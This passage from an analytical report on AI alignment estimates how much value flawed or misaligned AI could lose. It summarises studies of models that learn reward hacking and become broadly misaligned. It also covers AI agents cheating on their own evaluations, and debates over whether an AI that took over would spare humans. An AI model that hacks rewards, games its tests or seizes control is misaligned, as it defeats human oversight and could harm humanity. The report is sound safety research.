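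The experiments compared two remedies for the wider misalignment that can develop when a model learns to hack. The first was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still hacked, but its misalignment elsewhere stayed close to that of models that had never learned to hack. The second was to train the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this idea and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received no remedy.

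So a model can express the intended belief while later training changes its behaviour in ways the belief doesn't predict. This makes it hard to estimate the loss by asking an AI about its values. It is also uncertain how well the first remedy works. Dubiński and colleagues found that certain prompts could still bring out misalignment after similar instructions were used, and Jose and Stastny mention another replication in which the instruction had no measurable benefit.

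Grace expected an AI's goals to be close to human goals if training works roughly as intended. When a model learns reward hacking, training hasn't worked as intended, and the resulting error extends well beyond the tasks with the flawed reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had picked up hacking before reinforcement learning hacked more during it, and also hacked on unfamiliar kinds of task. Jose and Stastny built their coding problems to be hackable and gave the model hints, so their results can't be used to estimate how often such errors would arise by accident.

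### Whether models have coherent preferences

Value fragility is a claim about agents that rank outcomes consistently and intensely pursue the ones they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models rank outcomes consistently. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. For each model, they then looked for numerical values, or utilities, that would predict its choices.

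This worked better in larger models. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in less than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues instead asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

No developer would have chosen some of these values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan roughly as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's. These are examples of what this report earlier called wrong weights. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another. If that continues, dividing control among several AI systems may protect the future less than hoped, because the systems could share the same errors.

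To calculate these rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility to the logarithm of the quantity, and the fit was often very good. If an AI had such a utility function, going from a thousand lives to a million would add as much utility as going from a million to a billion. Each additional life would always add some utility, but less than the one before. But applying this to the resources of space would be a huge extrapolation. Their separate test of how models value the future covered no more than five years.

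Other researchers doubt that the rankings mean much. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings don't replicate when models are allowed to answer that they are indifferent. It also reports that trivial changes to a survey's format often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on the same dilemma in two logically equivalent wordings. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time under the first wording and 68.8% under the second.

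Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, instead tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and added three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each, making an ordered series of seven. The models then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the series met this standard on average, although the models picked the better version 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions directly.

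The standard is strict, because one small dip fails a whole series, and seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times. But it is also lenient, because a model that ignores the improvements completely passes. On a less strict measure of whether win rates move steadily in one direction, the average was 0.93 out of 1. So the models have some kind of preferences, but not the consistent ranking that the theory assumes. Ajayi and colleagues also found no clear increase in coherence with size. Within the GPT-5.4 family, without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores.

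Even if a model ranks outcomes coherently, the ranking might not affect what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that a utility model could predict the choices of seven language models, with 94.4% accuracy on pairs it hadn't seen. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A plain instruction to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

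This weakens the case that models will intensely optimise for the preferences they state. GPT-4o's odd exchange rates would do little harm if no model ever acted on them. But the incentives were hypothetical, and a model may have had no reason to think its essay would affect anything. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so consequences can influence their effort. Incoherence alone is also little reassurance, because an AI whose choices depend on wording might never fill the universe with one worthless thing but still wouldn't reliably produce what people value.

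### Repairing known failures

An estimate of the loss also depends on how many flaws developers can remove before an AI gains much power. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten flaws that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce each flaw. Each method used about 30 minutes of training on a single processor, and any that significantly damaged general ability was rejected.

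The agents improved the scores for all ten flaws. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the methods that experienced human researchers had proposed for seven of the flaws, though the humans had no chance to revise their ideas. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

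Part of the design guards against the failures described in the mathematical models. Each flaw had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements across them, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. So the agents couldn't sacrifice one test for another, as an AI can when its goal is a simple sum. When they optimised only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

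The repairs were partial; in two comparison runs on flattery, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model and hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from this cheating.

This is evidence against treating every flaw in today's models as permanent, and it should lower estimates of the loss from flaws that people can recognise and test for. It has little bearing on a concept of wellbeing that fails only when a civilisation can design new kinds of minds, because nobody has a test for that failure. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage at which Jose and Stastny's second remedy failed.

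## How the loss depends on what makes a future good

Two people could agree on every fact about the future a flawed AI would create, yet one could score it at 0.8 and the other at nearly 0 because they disagree about what makes a future good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how hard they are to satisfy. On easygoing views, a wide range of futures come close to the best feasible one, while on fussy views very few do. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. If so, an AI with fairly decent goals could lose most of the achievable value, and so could people with perfectly obedient AI.

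A view is fussy if mostly great futures, those it rates above 0.5, are very unlikely. The suggested threshold is a probability of 1%, assuming that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best.

### What a common-sense utopia could lack

Moorhouse and MacAskill use their common-sense utopia as a test case. It has a hundred billion happy and free people, many cultures to choose from, and hardly any suffering among animals or digital beings. This world could still lack most of the value that was possible, and its inhabitants might never notice. But someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose might see little left to improve.

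The most obvious problem with the common-sense utopia is its small size. A galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than one flourishing solar system. But the people in the utopia would have no selfish reason to expand it, because they would be no better off if it were larger.

A bigger population isn't always an improvement. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its wellbeing minus some positive critical level, so a life below that level subtracts value. Suppose the same resources could support 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each, or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, the larger population is better, with a value of 10 trillion compared with 1 trillion. With a critical level of 2, the smaller population has a value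 of 800 billion and the larger has a value of −10 trillion. An AI that followed the total view could therefore create a future in which everyone was glad to be alive but which was worse than extinction on the critical-level view.

Digital minds raise the same difficulty. If people own digital minds like software, those minds may be much worse off than they could have been, even if they don't suffer. If shutting one down counts as a death, and death is bad in itself, a society that runs each one for a single task and then shuts it down would cause an enormous number of these bad deaths. But giving digital minds full rights is also risky, because they could multiply faster than humans and soon hold most of the votes. That would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

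An AI can also lose value by counting too little or too much as part of wellbeing. Filling the universe with machines that only feel happiness would be a disaster if knowledge and friendship matter for their own sake. But if only experience matters, a universe of people making discoveries and forming friendships could waste most of the resources it could have used to create good experiences.

The first wave of space settlement might claim almost all the resources that will ever be available. If whoever arrives first keeps them, a few people could own nearly everything. Dividing them equally may give many shares to people who waste them. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of space as a nature preserve, which others would consider an immense waste.

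The longer list in *No Easy Eutopia* includes a wrong discount rate, where decision-makers give later benefits less weight when they shouldn't. An AI that discounted the future by 2% a year would give everything from 150 years onwards, however long the future lasted, less weight than three years of value today.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also appeal to history. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, often without seeing them as wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals a year live in misery, and their suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. By the standards of nearly every moral outlook, some catastrophe is happening now, whether it is abortion, preventable child deaths or the loss of faith.

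This is good evidence that people overlook serious moral errors. It is weaker evidence that a rich and free society would still contain them, because the common-sense utopia removes many of the flaws people complain about now, such as poverty and war.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, which would explain how a single flaw could reduce that value so much. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

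Small shortfalls can also cause a large loss when the factors multiply. If an AI fell 10% short on each of ten factors, it would achieve about 35% of the possible value, losing about two-thirds. To achieve 90%, it would need to reach about 99% on every factor.

In a toy model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. The best future in 10,000 is worth about 0.64. If values are rescaled so that this future is worth 1, the average future is worth about 0.05.

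They compare this with individual lives, where someone who has everything except freedom from chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to someone who has everything. This supports the idea that the value of one good thing depends on the others, but not that their values multiply exactly, because chronic pain can spoil much of a good life without making it nearly worthless.

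The results also depend on how one counts the factors. Splitting autonomy into freedom of movement and freedom of thought adds a factor without changing the future. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, points out that with hundreds of factors the average future might be worth around 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. The range assumed for each factor matters as much. If each of five factors fell between 0.8 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, the average future would be worth 0.59.

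The review also objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a negative value. Humanity might spread suffering wildlife through space or punish wrongdoers excessively, and such a future could be worse than extinction. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse accepts that the essays leave out negative futures. He says this was to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because the product of two negative factors is positive.

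### When the factors rise and fall together

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the factors are independent. A competent, well-meaning agent should do better than average on many of them at once. For instance, an agent that understands why suffering matters is more likely to treat digital minds decently and to weigh suffering sensibly against autonomy.

The table compares the case where the factors are independent with the opposite extreme, where they all have the same score. In both cases, each factor's score, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

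| Number of factors | Average value if independent | Chance of exceeding 0.5 if independent | Average value if identical | Chance of exceeding 0.5 if identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15% | 0.33 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3% | 0.25 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.08% | 0.17 | 13% |

With five factors, correlation alone can multiply the average value by more than five. The factors are presumably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a competent and well-meaning agent takes charge and scores 0.95 on all five factors, and that otherwise the factors are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The average value is then 0.25.

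Correlation also changes what an AI's score on one factor implies about its total. If an AI scores 0.9 on the first of five factors, its expected total is 0.06 when the other factors are independent and 0.59 when they are all the same. If it scores 0.2, the figures are 0.013 and 0.0003. Correlation therefore makes a high score much more reassuring and a low score more alarming. In experiments, training language models to behave badly in one narrow area made them misbehave on unrelated subjects, which suggests that an AI's errors are at least partly correlated.

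But competence doesn't guarantee correct moral views. An AI could be excellent at everything it tried and still believe that only pleasure matters, or that animals don't matter.

A narrow target also isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the companion essay, notes that very few ways of shaping metal make an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. This is why the definition of fussiness excludes futures in which people try much harder to find out what is best and do it. An AI that aimed at whatever is best might similarly reach a narrow target. But if its goal were slightly different and led somewhere else, pursuing that goal skillfully would not help it reach the target.

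### Why linear views are hard to satisfy

On a linear view, a good future needs both quantity and quality. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible future's value, assuming nothing good happened in the other galaxies.

On a linear view, a future can use every galaxy and still fall far short of the best one. At a large enough scale, each region of space adds to the total value independently of what the others contain. Some arrangement of matter must therefore produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't know what that arrangement is. It might be as large as a planet with a long history or as small as a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They expect nearly all other uses of the same resources to be less than half as good.

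Their reason is that value per unit of resources probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow this pattern. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Human brains are all much alike, so minds with other designs might be capable of far better experiences.

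This evidence is thin, since the survey asked people to put numbers on memories, and the intensity of an experience isn't its value per unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more convincingly that uncertainty alone can produce a fat tail. Suppose an AI fills space with ordinary good lives, and there is a 90% chance that nothing better was possible and a 10% chance that the best use of the resources was 1,000 times better. If an ordinary life is worth the same either way, the AI achieves about 1% of the expected value of the best use. Its average score is still 0.90, because it scores 1 in the likely case. On a linear view, a flawed AI can therefore have a good average score and lose nearly all the expected value.

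On a linear view, each region's value counts independently, so the billionth copy of a good galaxy adds as much value as the first. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's dislike of endless repetition has reason to hesitate before accepting this view.

Value might also grow faster than resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this view because it would justify accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

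### Why a ceiling on value doesn't always help

Linear views can seem fanatical. The common-sense utopia occupies one of about 10²² reachable stars, so on a linear view it is worth at most about 10⁻²² of the best feasible future. A 0.001% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would then be at least 10¹⁷ times better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This makes a bounded view attractive, but anyone who adopts one has to choose what to cap.

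A view on which value has diminishing returns most naturally applies them to the whole universe. But the universe may be vastly larger than the part humans can affect, and may contain many other civilisations. Humanity could then add only a tiny amount to the total, too little for returns to diminish noticeably. The second half of humanity's resources would add nearly as much value as the first half, so in practice the view would be linear in those resources.

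The other option is a ceiling on the difference humanity makes. Suppose prospect A gives the universe at least as good a chance as prospect B of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Awkwardly, someone who cares about humanity's difference in this way could still have to prefer B.

Even then, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose one unit is the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around one star, and x units of good are worth x/(x + 0.25). One unit is then worth 0.8, and the value approaches 1 as the number of units grows. Bad things follow the same curve, but with negative value. Separate aggregation applies the curve to the goods and to the bads, then adds the two values. Joint aggregation first subtracts the amount of bad from the amount of good, then applies the curve to the difference.

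| What the future contains | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 good star system | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 good star systems | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 10²² good, 1 bad | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| A million good galaxies, a million equally bad galaxies, and 1 extra good star system | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it more natural to total goods and bads separately before combining them. This separate aggregation makes the view so sensitive to suffering that one terrible star system among 10²² ruins the future. A small amount of good already brings the total for goods near its ceiling, so the rest of the universe can't compensate.

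Joint aggregation makes the view easygoing, but the last row shows a problem called scale tipping. Two million galaxies split evenly between good and bad are worth exactly 0, and adding one good star system raises the total to 0.8. It seems absurd that such a small change could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

They also see problems whether or not value has a lower limit. If it does, someone already near the limit should accept vast additional suffering for a small chance of improvement. If it doesn't, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh a near-certain wonderful one, which makes extinction look attractive. For example, if the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a 1-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels out a near-certain chance of the best.

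### The case for an easygoing view

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive. It seems bizarre to prefer a gamble that has a very slim chance of something better, and otherwise ends in extinction, to a world where everyone is free and wonderfully happy. Someone who trusts that reaction more than any theory has a good reason to hold an easygoing view.

They explain the reaction partly as a mistake like the one people make about their own lives. People think one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, then get it and want something else. But this habit could also mislead in the opposite direction, since people who always find something to improve might underrate a future that really was close to the best.

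Moorhouse and MacAskill's survey of moral views is also weaker evidence than it seems. They call easygoing views a narrow slice of the possibilities, but counting kinds of view doesn't show how likely each is to be right. Every option they consider has some hard-to-accept implication, and it isn't obvious that scale tipping is worse than the gambles that follow from the linear view. Scale tipping can also be avoided by multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of population size that approaches a ceiling. If good and bad galaxies balance, adding one good star system then hardly changes the average or the total value. This view would still need to count only humanity's contribution, so it wouldn't avoid every objection.

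Even people who accept a linear view might reasonably be delighted with a future that scores very low on it. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that the joy, freedom and discovery in a world with 10⁻⁵ of the best feasible value could far exceed everything humanity has achieved so far.

### Uncertainty about the moral view

Someone unsure which view is right might average the scores. If they give equal weight to one linear view and two bounded views, and the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each bounded view, the average is 0.53. But averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, a choice Moorhouse and MacAskill call entirely arbitrary.

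Two options illustrate the problem. The safety-focused option gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table treats eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. Dystopia scores −1 on the linear view and on the view with both a ceiling and a floor, but −10,000 on the view with only a ceiling.

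| Moral view | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling only | 0.77 | −999.30 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.53 | −332.70 |

The upside-focused option loses badly, but entirely because of the view with no floor. Without that view, the averages would be 0.41 and 0.60.

Other ways of putting the views on a common scale give different results. One assumes that the linear view and the ceiling-only view agree about how bad suffering is. Because the worst feasible future scores −1 on the linear view and −10,000 on the ceiling-only view, every linear score is multiplied by 10,000. If the two bounded views also agree about good futures, the averages become about 167 for the safety-focused option and 1,667 for the upside-focused one. A statistical method that gives each view's scores the same spread makes the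 options nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject assigning the best feasible future the same value on every view, because each view's weight would then depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humans could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would have had to cut the linear view's weight in decisions with familiar stakes by a factor of over a billion. It is hard to see why learning that more is at stake on a view should reduce its weight.

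On the methods of comparing these views that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. The linear view then has the most influence when every option is better than extinction, so even someone who thinks a bounded view is more likely may have to act as if value were fussy. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't press this argument strongly. They mention the reply that, before one knew the size of the universe, most of a linear view's weight would fall on possible worlds where far more value was achievable than in this one, so the view should have little influence here.

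Averaging scores for an AI's future across moral views requires a choice about how to compare those views, and the average alone doesn't show what that choice was. An average of 0.5 could mean that every view rates the future as half as good as it could be, or that half of the views rate it near 1 and the others near 0. In the second case, the loss could be enormous if more is at stake according to the views that rate it near 0.

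### Flawed AI and obedient AI

The same AI can look harmless or ruinous depending on the moral view. The table applies the linear view and the two bounded views from the aggregation example to three futures that a flawed AI might create.

| What the AI does | Linear | Bounded, joint | Bounded, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives people a common-sense utopia around one star and leaves the rest of space empty | nearly 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
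| Fills every star system with good lives that use resources 1% as well as possible | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Does the same but fills one star system with suffering | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

None of these futures requires a misaligned AI. People whose AI did exactly what they asked might be content with one solar system, or might fill the others with lives like their own because they never wondered whether something better was possible. The AI's obedience wouldn't correct a wrong theory of wellbeing, an unfair division of space or a law that treated conscious digital minds as property, and the AI could let people act on these mistakes much faster and on a far larger scale.

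Fussiness about value, like other kinds of pessimism about human-run futures, limits how much misalignment can destroy. If people with obedient AI would achieve 0.01 on a linear view and 0.8 on an easygoing one, a flawed AI that created nothing of value would destroy 0.01 on the first view and 0.8 on the second. On a linear view, misalignment destroys a lot of value only if people with aligned AI would do much better than their present values suggest, for example by thinking hard about ethics before settling other galaxies.

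On some views, a future can be good without human control. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that AI systems could run a near-best future if they reached the right moral view and acted on it. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who think a great future must be radically different from the present. The first group might see a civilisation run by thoughtful AI successors as empty, while the second might see a civilisation that preserved today's values forever as a failure.

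MacAskill concludes that developers should give advanced AI good, reflective values as well as making it corrigible, meaning willing to accept human correction. An AI with such values could help people notice errors that an obedient system would simply carry out. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* warns that an AI with a strong moral character could do great harm by guiding people's decisions if its values were slightly wrong. Whether MacAskill's proposal reduces the expected loss depends on whether people or AI systems would make the worse errors, and on whether they can still correct each other's.

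## When an AI gives human values a share of resources

An AI could understand human values perfectly and still care about them only a little. What people get from such an AI depends on how much weight it gives their values, and at least as much on how quickly its interest in each of its goals declines as that goal receives more resources.

### What a 1% weight buys

Suppose an AI controls all resources and puts a weight of 1% on human values and 99% on something worthless to people, such as paperclips. Resources serve both goals equally well, and the AI gives a share h of them to human values. If it values both goals linearly, it maximises

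0.01h + 0.99(1 − h).

Whatever the value of h, the share of resources given to human values, moving another unit to them adds 0.01 to the AI's utility and subtracts 0.99. The AI therefore sets h to 0 and people get nothing, as they would even if the weight on human values were 49%.

If the AI values both goals logarithmically, each doubling of a goal's resources adds the same amount of value. It then maximises

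0.01 ln h + 0.99 ln(1 − h).

Resources are best divided when an extra unit would do equal good in either use. If h is the share people get, this happens when 0.01/h = 0.99/(1 − h), so people get 1% of resources. If humanity can reach 20 billion galaxies, that is 200 million of them.

If human values are linear in resources, a 1% share is worth 1% of what people could have had. If they are bounded, so that a share h is worth h/(h + 0.001), the same 1% is worth 0.01/0.011, or about 91%, because a thousandth of the resources already provides half the maximum value. The value people get therefore depends on their own attitude to resources as well as the AI's, which determines the size of their share.

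The AI may treat its two goals differently. In the table, an AI with a bounded interest in a goal values a share x of resources at x/(x + 0.001).

| AI's interest in its other goal (weight 99%) | AI's interest in human values (weight 1%) | Share for human values | Worth on a linear human view | Worth on the bounded human view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear | Bounded | 0.2% | 0.2% | 69% |
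| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| Bounded | Bounded | 9% | 9% | 99% |
| Bounded | Linear | 69% | 69% | over 99% |

In the last row, the AI gives most of the universe to human values even though it puts 99 times as much weight on another goal. That goal is almost satisfied with 31% of resources, so the AI gains more by spending the rest on human values. The same calculation can also work against human values. An AI with a bounded interest in human values and a linear interest in paperclips would spend 69% of all resources on paperclips, even if it put 99% of its weight on human values and only 1% on paperclips.

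Forethought applies similar reasoning to people who become millions of times richer than anyone is today. Most of their resources will go to whichever of their preferences fades most slowly as they get richer. That preference might be altruistic, or it might be a wish to own galaxies as collector's items. Billionaires today hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. This is weak evidence about much richer people and weaker evidence about AI, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI's concern for people will be the preference that fades most slowly.

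A very small weight on people can be enough if the AI's concern for them is easy to satisfy. Suppose the AI values paperclips linearly and puts a weight of one in a million on people. Suppose also that giving people a billionth of all resources would half satisfy its concern for them. The AI would then give them about 3 parts in 100 million of all resources, which would satisfy 97% of that concern. If the weight were one in a trillion, it would give them nothing.

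People can also benefit if some resources serve one goal better than the other. Even the AI that values everything linearly would leave people anything that is more than 99 times as useful for human values as for making paperclips. Living people and the Earth might qualify, since an AI that cares about the people who already exist can't replace them.

### Why cheapness doesn't protect people

A powerful AI could keep people alive using very little of its resources. Redwood Research estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, causing it to lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Keeping people only as digital copies of their minds might use a trillionth.

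Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives a similar figure. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth by giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it would otherwise collect. Yudkowsky is arguing against people who think AI would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it. Similarly, the AI would accept even this small loss of energy only if leaving the gap served its goals.

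He also rejects the idea that people could trade with an AI for their sunlight. The economic principle of comparative advantage is that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia makes hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, but by specialising, Freedonia cuts its work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania from 50 to 45. This assumes that both countries keep their workers and land. If an AI could do more with the sunlight than people could ever offer in exchange, it would do better to take it. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay.

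*But why would the AI kill us?* likewise considers an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity and to conscious life in general. In the example above, these arguments concern a weight of zero. Yudkowsky accepts that the resources needed to keep humans alive would be no obstacle for an AI that did care. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could be supported with 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

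### The dispute over slight kindness

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI is unlikely to give human values zero weight. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he objects to the claim that an AI would almost certainly care too little to let anyone live. He defines kindness as the fraction of its resources that an agent would spend helping weaker agents that already exist get what they want.

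Christiano estimates that humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources in this way. He argues that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include a slightly kind one, and that there is little selection against a preference that takes so few resources to satisfy. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for at least appearing kind. He sees no good reason to think this training is less likely to produce kindness than evolution was. He thinks even the single example of humans makes extreme confidence in an AI's indifference unreasonable.

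Nate Soares doubts that humans are kind in this sense. He suspects that if people met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish between giving an AI all human values at a low weight and giving it only some of them. The 1% calculation applies to an AI that has all of them, but if an AI has only a few humanlike drives, a flourishing human society might not satisfy any part of its goal, whatever the weights.

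Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI's other preferences to distort any preference it has for preserving people. For example, an AI might acquire something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature. After becoming far more capable, it might pursue its curiosity without any conscious experience and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit its tastes. People might treat nature similarly. Even keen conservationists might want to remove agonising parasites and mosquitoes that kill children, because they also care about other things.

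Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could turn out badly. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that grants every wish within a small budget until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. Another AI holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they come to dislike them. A third counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations of the many ways to care about people slightly, not as predictions. They expect that the AI wouldn't acquire such a preference, or would lose it as it reflected on itself and changed its own design.

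Christiano replies that someone who wants to help usually notices when the people they are helping hate the plan, and tries something else. An AI could do the same without working out anybody's ideal values. Soares answers that people might accept every step of a process and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

Christiano's reply works well for disasters that people could see coming, because an AI that asked first and listened to the answer wouldn't replace humanity with nematodes. The reply works less well for slow changes that also alter what people want, because people would keep approving of them. Even then, an AI that cared about people's present wishes could respect a request to be left alone.

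The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Soares said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random goals would keep people and change them, rather than kill them. The supplement also concedes that developers would not need to list every human value, because they could in principle give an AI the goal of doing what people mean, or what they would want if they were wiser. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that present training methods can do this reliably, and they warn against inferring how much an AI cares about people from how it acts. An AI that acts kindly 95% of the time may still set aside nothing for people once it has far more options.

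### Survival without most of the cosmos

Redwood Research guesses that after a takeover by misaligned AI, there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it. If it does, they guess there is about a 20% chance that the motivation isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to it, or it might be in an industrial race that it would lose by being careful. It might also never act on such a minor priority, as often happens with people.

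Killing people might also make the takeover easier, and a slight preference for keeping them alive wouldn't stop the AI from doing so. Considering all this, Redwood Research guesses that about half of all people would die on average and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. It describes its notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. One commenter could put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people no higher than 10% to 15%.

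The same reader gave an example to show that we may learn little about the rest of the future from knowing that people survive. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, and gains 10 units for each star people use and 1,000 for each star it uses itself. To avoid killing 8 billion people, it would give up as many as 8 million stars. But it would never give people an extra star, because it would gain 10 units and lose 1,000. Everyone might live, perhaps happily, while the AI used nearly all of the roughly 10²² reachable stars for something else.

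How good such a share is depends on the moral view. Suppose people have a 75% chance of avoiding extinction and, if they do, always build a common-sense utopia around the Sun. On a bounded view that scores this utopia at 0.8, the expected score is 0.60. On a linear view, it is almost 0. The AI might also destroy the biosphere and keep people alive in a shelter, which would be much worse than utopia.

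The dispute over kindness therefore matters a great deal to people alive today and to anyone with a bounded view. It matters much less to someone with a linear view, because the difference between an AI giving humans a trillionth of resources and giving them a millionth is negligible on that view. Soares and Yudkowsky say that losing all but a millionth of the universe would be a cosmic tragedy even if the remaining people were happy. Christiano also thinks that handing control to AI would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody.

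### Many AI systems that don't share your values

The cases so far assume that a single AI decides how to use everything. People often feel that a future shared by many AI systems would be safer, even if none of them had quite the right values. Carlsmith asks why it would be. He imagines a future steered by many agents, each with values slightly different from yours, in which your own values have no power.

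The agents might divide up the universe and each optimise its own part as hard as a sole ruler would have. If you would find each agent's ideal worthless, a universe split between paperclips, staples and thumbtacks would be no better for you than one filled with paperclips. Or the agents might bargain until they all pursued one combined goal, and they would then act as a single optimiser.

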